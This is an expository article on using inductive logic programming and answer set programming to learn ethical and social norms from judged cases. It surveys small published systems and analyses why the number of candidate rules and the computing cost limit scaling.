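# Scaling limits of learning norms as logical rules

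## How logical rules are learned from judged cases

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning that turns examples into logical rules. The rules take the form "this holds if these other things hold", which a person can read and a computer can run, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned as a large collection of numbers. Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991. Researchers have long used ILP in science, for example to work out which chemical features make one drug more active than another (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*).

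Some researchers have also used ILP to learn norms. A norm is a rule saying that an action is permitted, required or forbidden under stated conditions. People often find it hard to write out such a rule with all its exceptions, and much easier to judge whether somebody did wrong in a particular case. ILP starts from cases that people have described and judged, and looks for rules that reproduce those judgments. Most published demonstrations cover small fields, such as customer service or a few articles of a criminal code, and use a handwritten vocabulary.

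Take a home-help robot that moves about a flat. The residents want some privacy, and they judge what the robot does from day to day. The norm they have in mind, though none of them has ever spelled it out, is this:

```
violation :- enters(R), occupied(R), not invited(R), not emergency.
```

The robot commits a violation if it enters a room that somebody is in, nobody has invited it into that room, and there is no emergency.

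### Facts, rules and answer sets

The smallest unit here is an atom such as `occupied(bedroom)`, which consists of a predicate, naming a property or relation, and the object it applies to. An atom that stands alone with a full stop is a fact. A rule has a head to the left of the `:-` sign and a body of conditions to the right, and the head is true whenever all the conditions are. Capital letters mark variables, so `R` stands for any room. Because `enters(R)` and `occupied(R)` use the same letter, both conditions hold only if the robot enters a room that somebody is in, so a robot that enters an empty kitchen while a resident sleeps in the bedroom has done nothing wrong.

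The word `not` expresses negation as failure, which means that `not invited(R)` is true when the program cannot derive `invited(R)`. It does not require proof that no invitation took place. If a resident calls the robot in and the microphone does not pick it up, the program treats the robot as uninvited. The benefit is that nobody has to list everything that is not happening.

With `not` in the rules, it is no longer obvious what follows from a program. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming*, gave a definition in 1988, and answer set programming (ASP), the logic language behind most of the learners discussed here, rests on it. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, restate the definition, and it comes down to a test that one can do by hand:

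1. Replace the variables of every rule with every fitting object. This step is called grounding. In a flat with a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, the robot's rule becomes three rules.
2. Guess a set of true atoms.
3. Delete each rule that has a condition `not A` where `A` is in the guess. Then strike out the `not` conditions in the rules that remain.
4. Work out what follows from the facts and the remaining rules. If the result is exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set.

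Suppose the facts are `enters(bedroom)` and `occupied(bedroom)`, and the guess is those two atoms plus `violation`. The guess contains neither `invited(bedroom)` nor `emergency`, so the bedroom rule stays and simplifies to `violation :- enters(bedroom), occupied(bedroom)`. `violation` follows, and the guess passes. If the facts also include `emergency`, step 3 deletes all three copies of the rule, and the only answer set contains the three facts and no `violation`. The extra fact removed a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary deductive logic. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic.

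A program can have several answer sets, or none. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, illustrate this with coins. A coin shows heads if it does not show tails, and tails if it does not show heads. For a single coin, these rules give two answer sets. The robot's program contains no such loop, so each situation has exactly one answer set.

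### The four parts of a learning task

Law and colleagues describe ILASP, a system that learns answer set programs from examples. FastLAS, from the same group at Imperial College London, is faster but more restricted. D'Asaro (2026) describes the four parts of a FastLAS learning task in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*.

Background knowledge is whatever the learner may take as given in every case. For the robot it is a list of rooms, but it could also include rules, for instance that a room is occupied whenever a person is in it.

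The language bias fixes which predicates, variables and constants a learned rule may use. It usually takes the form of mode declarations, one for each permitted head or condition. In FastLAS's notation the robot's would be:

```
room(kitchen). room(bedroom). room(bathroom).

#modeh(violation).
#modeb(enters(var(room))).
#modeb(occupied(var(room))).
#modeb(not invited(var(room))).
#modeb(not emergency).
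#maxv(1).
```

The first line is background knowledge. `#modeh` permits a head, `#modeb` permits a condition, and the last line allows one variable per rule. These declarations define the rule space, the set of all rules they permit. A rule can include or omit each of four conditions, so this space has only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules, from the bare `violation.` (everything is always a violation) to the full norm. (FastLAS would also append `room(R)` to any rule with a variable; the rules below leave it out.) The learner returns a hypothesis, which is a set of rules chosen from the rule space. The 16 rules can form 65,536 such sets, counting the empty one.

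The learner can only return rules within the space that the declarations define. Corapi, Russo and colleagues (2011), in *Normative Design using Inductive Learning*, call the choice of declarations crucial and leave it to the human designer. A larger set covers more of the problem but takes more computing time, while too small a set may yield only part of a solution.

Each example has a context, a small program that describes one situation and applies only to that example. Each example also lists atoms that must hold in that situation (inclusions) and atoms that must not (exclusions). A hypothesis covers a positive example if, combined with the background knowledge and the context, it has at least one answer set that contains all the inclusions and none of the exclusions. It covers a negative example if no answer set meets those conditions. Each of the robot's situations has a single answer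 set, so the difference between positive and negative examples does not matter here, and a resident's "that was fine" can be a positive example that excludes `violation`.

The scoring function assigns each rule a penalty, so that the learner can choose between hypotheses that fit the cases equally well. The penalty is usually one point for the head and one for each condition, which favours short rules. The full norm's penalty is then 5.

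### Five judged cases

The residents have judged the following five cases. One of them is called Anna.

| Case | What happened | Context | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot enters the bedroom while Anna is reading there | `enters(bedroom). occupied(bedroom).` | violation |
| 2 | The robot waits in the corridor; Anna is in the bedroom | `occupied(bedroom).` | no violation |
| 3 | The robot enters the empty kitchen; Anna is in the bedroom | `enters(kitchen). occupied(bedroom).` | no violation |
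| 4 | Anna calls the robot into the bedroom and it enters | `enters(bedroom). occupied(bedroom). invited(bedroom).` | no violation |
| 5 | Smoke fills the flat; the robot enters the bathroom, uninvited, to fetch Anna | `enters(bathroom). occupied(bathroom). emergency.` | no violation |

Case 1 removes none of the sixteen rules. All four permitted conditions are true in it, so every rule derives a violation, which matches the judgment. The case does rule out the empty hypothesis, which never derives a violation. The shortest rule that fits is the absurd `violation.`, which has a length of 1.

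In case 2 the robot stays outside. The eight rules without `enters(R)` still derive a violation, because the bedroom is occupied and there is no invitation or emergency, so the learner discards them. The shortest of the remaining eight is `violation :- enters(R).`, which would forbid the robot to enter any room.

Case 3 removes the four remaining rules that lack `occupied(R)`, since the robot did enter the kitchen. The rules that have both conditions survive even though somebody was in the bedroom at the time, because no single room was both entered and occupied. The cheapest is now `violation :- enters(R), occupied(R).`

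Four rules are left, and the simplest is already a reasonable default. Case 4 is a counter-example to it, because the robot and resident are in the same room but the judgment is "no violation". The two rules that ignore invitations still derive a violation, so they are ruled out. Only a rule that includes `not invited(R)` can treat case 1 as a violation and case 4 as no violation, so every remaining rule contains this exception.

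Two rules remain, one with the condition `not emergency` and one without it. Case 5 eliminates the shorter rule, under which the robot would have committed a violation by fetching Anna out of the smoke. The remaining rule is the norm the residents had in mind.

Eliminating rules one at a time is valid here because once a rule derives a violation, nothing in the program can cancel it. Any hypothesis containing a rule that gives a wrong result in one case is therefore also wrong. In answer set programs generally, by contrast, adding a rule can stop a hypothesis from covering examples it covered before, so most ASP learners take in all the examples at once, as Law and colleagues explain. One version of ILASP still works much like the walk-through. It starts with the empty hypothesis, looks for an example that the current hypothesis doesn't cover, adds it to a list, and learns again from the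 whole list. It repeats this until it finds no more uncovered examples.

The result also depends on what the cases and vocabulary leave out. Without case 5, the learner would have stopped at the shorter rule, and the gap would have gone unnoticed until a fire. If the language bias had not allowed `emergency`, the room's name would have been the only difference between cases 1 and 5 in the remaining vocabulary. No permitted rule could then have distinguished the violation from the non-violation, so FastLAS would have reported that the task has no solution.

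Corapi and colleagues ran into a related problem in a file-sharing system whose users had to share a block of data before they could download another. VIP users were exempt, but the designer's rules omitted this. In a test scenario, a VIP downloaded twice without sharing, and the designer marked this as not a violation. The learner added the exception `not isVIP(X)` to the right rule, but in the same step it deleted a condition from another rule, which made the system produce unwanted violations at every point in time. The scenario had ruled out only a few specific violations. After the designer required that no others occur, the learner learned the intended rules.

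### What the learner minimises

So far every judgment has been binding. People make mistakes, though, and two residents may disagree. ILASP and FastLAS therefore let the user put a penalty on an example, which is the price of leaving it uncovered. An example without a penalty stays binding. The learner looks for the hypothesis H with the lowest total score:

S(H) = Σ cost(r) + Σ penalty(e)

The first sum runs over the rules r in H, and the second over the examples e that H does not cover. In ILASP, the cost of a rule is its length, while FastLAS lets the user define the cost.

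Suppose cases 1 to 4 are binding and case 5, the fire, has a penalty of 1. The full norm scores 5. The rule without `not emergency` also scores 5, with 4 for its length and 1 for the uncovered case, so the scores don't favor either letting the robot enter during a fire or forbidding it. With a penalty of 2, the full norm wins by a point, and two separate fires with a penalty of 1 each would have the same effect. The scoring favors an exception only when the penalties for the cases it covers add up to more than the length it adds. A rare exception covers few cases, so whether it is learned depends heavily on how large a penalty someone assigns to each one.

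Penalties can also prevent a norm from being learned. If case 1 has a penalty of 1 and the other four cases stay binding, the empty hypothesis has the lowest score, 1, so no rule is learned. D'Asaro shows the same effect with two examples that contradict each other. FastLAS learns a rule when their penalties are 3 and 1, but returns the empty hypothesis when the penalties are swapped.

Rule penalties matter when more than one rule fits the cases. If a smoke alarm rang in case 5 and the language bias also allowed `not alarm`, two rules of equal length would fit all five judgments, but they would give different verdicts if burnt toast set off the alarm. D'Asaro gives an abstract example in which either of two conditions explains the data, and penalties of 10 for one and 1 for the other determine which of them FastLAS picks. A designer who distrusts the alarm could likewise set penalties that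 favor the rule without it. That preference would come from the designer, since the residents' judgments fit both rules equally well.

### Why norms suit this language

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, give the general argument for combining ASP with ILP. They argue that ethical rules are defaults, which normally hold but have exceptions. Codes of conduct consist of broad principles such as honesty or confidentiality, and experts can hardly write down in advance the detailed rules that would connect these principles to every situation, so the rules need to be learned from cases. But judged cases are scarce in ethics, which counts against methods that need thousands of them, and people have to be able to inspect the learned rules before they trust them.

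The point about defaults is the best supported of these. Criminal law has many defaults. Dovier and colleagues encode the Italian offence of theft by snatching as theft with violence against the object and `not` violence against the person, because violence against the person makes the offence robbery. Athakravi, Law and colleagues (2015), in *Automated inference of rules with exception from past legal cases using ASP*, observe that court cases sometimes reveal exceptions that the written rules did not consider, and that later cases may reveal exceptions to those exceptions. The robot's norm also gained exceptions from later cases. FOLD, another family of learners, is designed for such rules, and according to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), its algorithms learn defaults with exceptions from small datasets.

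*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), gives a worked example in which a trainer judged the replies of a customer-service chatbot. The first reply promoted a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight, and the trainer marked it as unethical. From this case the learner produced a rule that every answer is unethical. After the second case, an acceptable reply backed by evidence, the rule covered only answers without supporting evidence. By the fourth case the learner had added a second rule, against answers that spread a false belief. The set of examples was small and hand-made, and the paper left a trial in real conversations to future work.

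Dyoub and colleagues attribute the small number of cases needed to background knowledge, which steers the learner towards sensible rules. Five cases were enough for the robot because somebody had already picked out the four conditions that matter and left out everything else, such as the time of day and the colour of the door. Dovier and colleagues gave ILASP around 22 judgments on theft and robbery, but they also specified the rule space, which contained only 11 rules. In such a case, people have already supplied much of what the learner would otherwise have to learn. Cropper and Dumančić report that over-reliance on hand-crafted background knowledge is a common criticism of ILP as a whole.

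Some experimental evidence suggests that people can understand learned rules. Dyoub and colleagues cite a study by Muggleton and others in which participants could not work out a relational concept from the data, but applied it correctly once given the definition an ILP system had learned. This readability is an advantage for norms because a resident who reads the robot's rule after case 4 can see that it does not mention emergencies, and can object before there is a fire.

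This way of learning norms runs into three problems in settings larger than a flat with three rooms and four conditions. The number of candidate rules multiplies with the predicates and variables that the language bias allows; one more optional condition would have doubled the robot's sixteen candidates. Grounding copies each rule for every fitting combination of objects, so the program the solver has to handle grows with the number of rooms, people and moments in time. And before the learner can use a single judgment, a person or another system has to supply predicates such as `occupied`, `invited` and `emergency` and determine when each is true.

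## The normative domains that rule learners have handled

Most published systems that learn ethical rules have worked in domains about as small as the robot's flat. A typical system learns one to five rules from four to six cases, each with one to five features. One system learned from about 4,000 examples, but they came from a simulated car rather than from people's judgments.

### Weighing a few duties

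Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, did much of the early work. They built on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. A person should normally fulfil each duty, but a stronger one can override it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, beyond consulting one's intuition. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen used ILP to learn such a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

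The MedEthEx system handles a single dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment, and the health worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The three relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction, and the learner uses the differences between the two actions' scores.

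In one training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. Accepting the refusal scores −2 on harm, −2 on good and +2 on autonomy, while trying again scores +2, +2 and −1, so the differences are −4, −4 and +3. Accepting is still the right action because the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

The dilemma has only 18 possible cases (3 × 3 × 2), because the harm at stake has three levels, the benefit has three, and the patient's decision is either fully autonomous or not. Anderson and colleagues trained the system on four of these cases, plus four negative examples that they made by swapping the two actions. The learner returned four clauses, each of which sets minimum values for the differences. Under these clauses together, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would either cause some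 harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

These clauses also gave the right action in the other 14 cases. This is real generalisation, but it was not hard, because the decision is fully autonomous in nine of the 18 cases and a single clause decides all nine. A table with 18 rows would do the same job as the learned rules. The verdicts came from two bioethicists' published views and the project's own ethicist.

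The Andersons' next system, EthEl, decides how often to remind a patient to take medicine and when to notify an overseer such as a doctor. It again weighs three duties: the benefit of the medicine, the harm of missing it, and the patient's autonomy. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) describes a later eldercare robot that compares six actions on seven duties. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports running that system both in simulation and on a physical robot.

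Anderson and Anderson (2014) dropped the fixed list of duties in *GenEth*. An ethicist enters a case and names the features that matter in it, and the program adds them to its vocabulary. If two cases have identical features but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must name another feature or allow finer degrees of an existing one. The vocabulary can therefore grow with the cases, although a person still supplies every entry.

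Anderson and Anderson's worked example is a car that may take control from its driver. The example has six cases and five features: avoiding collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people. In one case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the car should not intervene. GenEth learned a principle with five alternative clauses, which Anderson and Anderson acknowledge does not cover everything such a car would have to do.

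GenEth was also tested more seriously than most of these systems. Five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains: reminders to take medicine, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. However, about 60 per cent of the questions were training cases, and one of the ethicists, who had worked on the project, agreed with the program every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 per cent. Only two of the eight driving questions were new.

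The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx handles. Its developers had chosen biomedical ethics partly because they expected more agreement there than in other fields.

### Customer service, a care home and a teenager's message

Dyoub and colleagues gave their customer-service chatbot six cases and three permitted conditions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi apply a similar method to human employees in a companion paper, *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. In one of its five examples, an employee praises a product as environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the customer's request, and the trainer marks the answer as unethical. The other four examples use placeholders such as `xxx` instead of actual phrases, with their properties filled in by hand.

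From these examples XHAIL, an older learner of answer set programs, learned the rule that an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and irrelevant. All three unethical answers had both properties and the two acceptable answers had neither, so either condition alone would also have fitted the examples. The examples therefore don't show whether an irrelevant but harmless remark is unethical, or a slogan that answers the customer's question. Dyoub and colleagues then added two more scenarios, in which an employee discloses a client's information or speaks badly of a competitor, and XHAIL learned three rules.

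The care-home domain is equally small. *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) describes a robot called Hal that learns from a human teacher. In the first of two case studies, a resident asks Hal to take insulin from another resident. Hal learns from six labelled observations and one predicate, `notdiabetic`, that taking the insulin is unethical unless the program can derive that the other resident is not diabetic. Because the rule uses negation as failure, Hal refuses when it has no information about whether that resident is diabetic, which is the safer default.

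The second study concerns residents who want to leave their rooms during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has six observations and two predicates, one for going out and one for a positive test. The learned rule makes it unethical for Hal to help someone go out at a time point when that person is positive.

This rule applies only if the positive result and the outing have the same time point. Dyoub and colleagues illustrate it with a resident who tested positive two days earlier, and they have Hal refuse to take her to the gym. To refuse, Hal would need another rule that keeps a person positive for several days, but one of the six observations labels an outing just after a positive result as not unethical. Neither case study includes a test on held-out observations, and even a small one would have revealed this problem.

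The smallest ethical example comes from Wang, Li and Bao (2024), *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, and concerns a chatbot for teenagers' mental health. A teenager writes "I am so sad, I want to die", and people suggest how the chatbot should respond. Some suggest restraining the teenager, while others maliciously suggest encouraging the teenager. A language-processing tool turns the message into two facts, `sad` and `want_to_die`. The learner scores each candidate rule by the examples it covers minus those that conflict with it, and keeps the highest-scoring one, which is to restrain a user who wants to die.

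Wang and colleagues call this a toy dilemma. They tested whether the rule agrees with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm. The rule does agree, but the score does not depend on those laws. If most of the suggestions had been malicious, the same procedure would have kept the opposite rule.

The theft and robbery task of Dovier and colleagues, which has about 22 judgments, is not much larger, and neither is the file-sharing system of Corapi and colleagues.

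### A driving policy with thousands of examples

Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, used ILP to look for readable rules that explain the behaviour of a simulated car. The car had already learned to drive by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The rewards put pedestrians' safety ahead of the passengers' safety and of reaching the destination.

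ILASP received 4,000 examples taken from about 36,000 runs, along with a space of roughly 300 candidate rules. Within about five seconds it found three rules that cover about 70 per cent of the examples. Under one rule, the car moves fast in a direction if the goal is more than one unit away and the pedestrian is more than two units away.

Veronese and colleagues then used these rules to control the car in 1,000 random scenarios. The car needed fewer steps than under the original policy and hit pedestrians about as often (0.07 times per run against 0.077). It also hit obstacles an average of 0.33 times per run, which never happened under the original policy. None of the three rules has a condition about obstacles, although the vocabulary included their positions. The researchers attribute 79 per cent of the obstacle collisions to a default action they had added for situations no rule covers,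 and they conclude that the rules perform slightly better than the original policy. That conclusion is hard to accept for obstacles, because the car also has to act when no rule applies.

This is by far the largest set of examples, and the only one with a large test. But no person judged the 4,000 actions. The labels record what the trained car did, so the learner could turn the car's bad driving into rules as easily as its good driving.

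| System | Task | Cases | Features or conditions | Rules learned | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Accept or challenge a refusal of treatment | 4, plus 4 mirror images | 3 duties | 4 clauses | The other 14 possible cases |
| GenEth, driving | Take control from the driver or not | 6 | 5 | 5 clauses | 8 questions to five ethicists, 2 of them new |
| Employee monitoring | Judge a customer-service answer | 5 | 2, each with its opposite | 1 | None on new answers |
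| Customer-service chatbot | Judge the chatbot's own answers | 6 | 3 | 2 after four cases | None in real conversations |
| Care robot, insulin | Take insulin from a resident | 6 | 1 | 1 | None on held-out cases |
| Care robot, COVID-19 | Help a resident go out | 6 | 2 | 1 | None on held-out cases |
| Mental-health chatbot | Restrain or encourage a suicidal user | 1 message with conflicting advice | 2 | 1 | Agreement with Asimov's laws |
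| Driving policy | Explain a trained car's moves | About 4,000 | Positions of goal, pedestrians and obstacles | 3 | 1,000 simulated scenarios |

### What a realistic domain would contain

The number of cases alone is a poor measure of how hard a normative domain is to learn. Even if someone recorded 10,000 refusals of treatment, MedEthEx would have only 18 different situations to handle. Five other quantities are better measures.

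The first is the number of norms, including their exceptions, that must hold together. No system in the table learned more than five clauses. A related measure is the number of relevant predicates, those that change the verdict in at least one situation. This number never exceeds five in the table, although the Andersons' eldercare robot had seven duties.

The number of objects and time points also matters, because a norm about people and rooms applies to every combination of person and room. The insulin study declared seven people and ten time points. The sample scenario for the driving policy had one car and two pedestrians.

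Conflicting labels also make learning harder, and many of the demonstrations avoid them. MedEthEx can learn only where experts agree, and the Andersons argue that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Wang and colleagues measured the effect of conflicts, but on annotated video of people meeting and moving about rather than on ethics. They replaced a small share of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples. Their learner's F1 score on held-out data, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.933 with 0.1 per cent of labels inconsistent and 0.664 with 1 per cent. In the GenEth test, 12 per cent of the ethicists' answers differed from the program's. That figure does not measure inconsistency among labels, but it suggests that a learner of norms will meet far more disagreement than Wang and colleagues' experiment contained.

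Finally, a realistic domain keeps producing new situations. Some are new combinations of known features. On MedEthEx's scale, the difference between two actions can take nine values for each duty, so three duties allow 729 combinations and Ross's full list of seven would allow almost 4.8 million. Most of these would never arise (the treatment dilemma has only 18 cases), but nobody could judge them all in advance. Other situations involve a feature that the vocabulary lacks, as the fire in the robot's flat would if nobody had thought of `emergency`.

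A normative domain counts as realistic here if it has at least dozens of interacting norms and dozens of relevant predicates, a changing set of objects and times, some conflicting judgments, and situations absent from the training cases. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgment, but every domain in the table falls well short on the number of norms.

Laws that have been translated into logic give an idea of how many rules a normative domain can need. In the 1980s, researchers at Imperial College London wrote a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program of roughly 150 rules. The DAPRECO knowledge base, which formalises the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has 966 rules. 271 express obligations, 76 express permissions, and the other 619 mostly define what counts as what. People wrote both sets of rules by hand, so they show that logic can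 express norms on this scale, but not that a program can learn them from cases.

Collections of everyday norms are much larger. Social Chemistry 101 contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, for instance that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. NormBank has about 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting, the roles of the people in it and other circumstances. Crowd workers wrote these norms, many of which overlap, and no single robot would need them all. A care-home robot might need only a few hundred. But even the British Nationality Act program has about 30 times as many rules as GenEth's driving principle has clauses.

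### Computing cost and domains that nobody tried

These systems may be small because larger tasks required too much computation, or only because the researchers did not attempt them. The clearest evidence for a computational limit comes from the customer-service work. On an ordinary laptop, XHAIL took 1.7 seconds for one scenario and 9.4 seconds for three. The increase came from the step that searches for the final rules, which went from 0.055 to 8.8 seconds. Dyoub and colleagues say that XHAIL scales poorly as examples accumulate because it processes all the positive examples at once and searches for whole sets of rules. It also has to start again whenever a new case arrives.

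Nine seconds is manageable, so the concern is how the time may grow, and it is specific to XHAIL. For the chatbot, Dyoub and colleagues switched to ILED, which revises its existing rules as cases come in. Wang and colleagues found that ILED fails when labels contradict each other, so they designed their own learner. It keeps a record of past candidate rules, which they warn may require more time and memory as data accumulate.

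Computing demands also shaped the driving study. Veronese and colleagues gave ILASP a separate learning task for each action to improve its performance, which assumes that the rules for one action do not depend on those for another. That assumption may be harmless for moving fast or slowly, but it would be worse for norms that refer to each other, such as a duty to report that arises only after someone breaks a prohibition. Still, ILASP processed 4,000 examples in about five seconds. The number of examples alone therefore cannot explain why other researchers stopped at six, although those 300 candidate rules came from a narrow vocabulary.

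The papers on MedEthEx, GenEth and the care robot give other reasons for the small scale. Anderson and colleagues left out justice, the fourth duty in the theory of biomedical ethics that they used, because the treatment dilemma did not involve it. They left to future work the question of whether bioethicists agree about cases that involve justice. Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the driving principle, but stopped at six. Dyoub and colleagues call the scarcity of training examples a main challenge for the care robot and plan to collect many more scenarios. Access-control systems largely avoid this shortage because they can log a decision for every request.

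Nobody gave the learners in these three systems a larger task, so the systems provide no evidence about whether rule learning succeeds or breaks down in larger ethical domains. The measurements from XHAIL do support a claim about scaling, but it applies to a particular search method and might not hold for a learner that searches differently.

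## How the number of candidate rules grows

The home-help robot's rule space had only 16 rules because the designer had fixed in advance whether each condition was negated. For example, `occupied(R)` could appear only without `not`, and `invited(R)` only with it. A designer who doesn't know the norm yet has less reason to rule out the other form of each condition. If the declarations allow both forms, each of the four predicates can be present, negated or absent, and the number of possible rule bodies rises from 2^4 = 16 to 3^4 = 81.

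The same count works for any number of predicates, as long as each rule has at most one variable. With b predicates that may all be negated, there are 3^b bodies, so ten predicates give 59,049 bodies and twenty give about 3.5 billion. A predicate that may not be negated contributes a factor of 2 instead of 3. The number of candidate rules is the number of bodies multiplied by the number of permitted heads.

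*FastLAS* (Law, Russo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example for checking this method. It has two heads, `p` and `q`, and four conditions, `r`, `s`, `t` and `u`, of which only `r` and `s` may be negated. The method gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 rules, the same number that ILASP computes.

In a second example, D'Asaro declares one head and two predicates about birds, `winged` and `penguin`. This would give nine rules, but ILASP lists ten. It leaves out the four bodies in which the variable has no positive condition, because nothing in them specifies which birds the rule is about. It then uses each of the five remaining bodies twice, once with the head and once without. A rule without a head is a constraint, which forbids its conditions from holding together. For b predicates, leaving out the bodies with no positive condition reduces the number of bodies from 3^b to 3^b − 2^b, a reduction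 of less than 2 per cent when there are ten predicates.

Limiting rule length helps far more. If a rule may have at most four conditions, twenty predicates give 87,441 possible bodies instead of 3.5 billion. But the robot's norm already has four conditions, so adding another exception would put it outside the rule space. The designer could define a single predicate in the background knowledge, such as `excused(R)`, to cover several exceptions, but would have to know those exceptions beforehand.

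### Predicates that relate two things

Many norms depend on relations, such as who is in which room or who is responsible for whom. A two-place predicate can take any of v variables in each place, so p such predicates yield p × v^2 possible atoms. An atom with or without `not` is called a literal, so there are twice as many literals as atoms.

Take twenty two-place predicates and three variables. That makes 20 × 9 = 180 atoms and 360 literals. The number of bodies with at most four literals is the number of ways to choose none, one, two, three or four of the 360:

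1 + 360 + 64,620 + 7,711,320 + 688,235,310 = 696,011,611

So there are about 0.7 billion rule bodies. Adding a fourth variable raises the number of literals to 640 and the number of bodies to about 7 billion.

Some of these are duplicates, because swapping the names of two variables throughout a rule doesn't change its meaning. Three variables have 6 orders and four have 24, so each body appears at most that many times. That leaves at least 116 million different bodies with three variables and 290 million with four. A few more are useless because they contain both an atom and its negation.

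For a fixed maximum length k, the number of bodies is roughly (2pv^2)^k / k!. When k = 4, doubling the number of predicates p multiplies the number of bodies by about 16, and doubling the number of variables v multiplies it by about 256.

Types reduce the total. Suppose each of the twenty predicates relates a person to a room, and the three variables stand for two people and one room. Each predicate yields two atoms instead of nine, and the number of bodies falls from 0.7 billion to about 1.7 million. Types help less with relations such as guardianship, which hold between two people.

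### Sets of rules

A hypothesis can be any subset of the rule space, so N rules give 2^N hypotheses. For the 72 rules above, that is about 4.7 × 10^21. For 0.7 billion rules, the count has about 210 million digits.

These figures exaggerate the difficulty, since nobody wants a hypothesis with millions of rules. If a hypothesis may contain at most five rules, the 72-rule space has about 15 million hypotheses. A learner also doesn't have to test every one. Cropper and Dumančić explain that many ILP systems order rules by generality. If a rule fails to derive a positive example, adding conditions to it won't help, so the learner can skip every rule made that way. If a rule wrongly derives a negative example, every more general rule does too, so the learner can skip those as well. The size of the space is therefore an upper limit on the search, and how much a system can skip depends on its method.

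### Why ILASP lists every rule

ILASP starts by listing every rule in the rule space. The first two versions then translate the learning task into an answer set program and pass it to Clingo, a general-purpose ASP solver, which picks the rules that make up the hypothesis. Clingo can pick only from rules that the translation contains. The full list also ensures that the hypothesis is optimal, because no better one can depend on a rule that ILASP left out. However, the work of listing the rules grows with the vocabulary, even if the task has only five cases.

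Law and colleagues describe the development of ILASP as a series of algorithms, each of which removes a weakness of the one before. ILASP1 searches hypotheses in order of length. At each length, it finds every hypothesis that covers the positive examples but fails on a negative one, and excludes each individually, though there can be a great many. ILASP2 finds one such hypothesis, identifies why it fails, and excludes every other hypothesis that would fail for the same reason. This made it orders of magnitude faster on tasks with negative examples.

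ILASP2i, the version that works through a growing list of uncovered examples as in the walk-through of the robot's cases, can be over 100 times faster than ILASP2 on tasks with hundreds of examples. But it loses this advantage when examples have penalties, because it may have to collect many similar examples before their combined penalties justify adding a rule. On large noisy tasks it is often slower than ILASP2.

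ILASP3 handles noise by translating an example into conditions on the hypothesis, such as including at least one rule from a certain set. It then checks which other examples depend on the same conditions. If a hypothesis violates these conditions, ILASP3 can add the penalties for all those examples at once.

Law and colleagues summarise which version scales with what:

| Scales with | ILASP1 | ILASP2 | ILASP2i | ILASP3 |
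|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative examples | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of examples | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noise | No | No | No | Yes |
| Size of the rule space | No | No | No | No |

The driving study did not reach this limit because ILASP had only about 300 candidate rules to list. A rule space of 0.7 billion is more than two million times as large. At 100 bytes per rule, the list alone would take about 70 gigabytes.

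ILASP4 addresses a related problem in ILASP3, whose conditions can become extremely large when there are many possible hypotheses because they have to describe exactly which hypotheses cover an example. ILASP4 uses conditions that every covering hypothesis must meet, even if some other hypotheses meet them too. It may need more rounds, but each round takes less computation. *Conflict-driven Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) describes the method that ILASP3 and ILASP4 share. ILASP4 still builds the whole rule space, and D'Asaro's list of ten rules comes from that version. FastLAS and Popper use different designs that avoid building the whole space. FastLAS keeps only two of the 72 rules in the example above, and *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) describes Popper.

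### What the worst case implies

Some of the difficulty comes from the learning problem itself, not from ILASP. *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) analyses two questions: whether a given hypothesis solves a learning task, and whether the task has any solution. The answers depend on what it means to cover an example. Brave induction requires the examples to hold in at least one answer set, while cautious induction requires them to hold in every answer set. ILASP can express both requirements.

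| Kind of learning task | Does this hypothesis solve it? | Does any hypothesis solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brave induction | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Cautious induction | DP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ILASP, with or without noise | DP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

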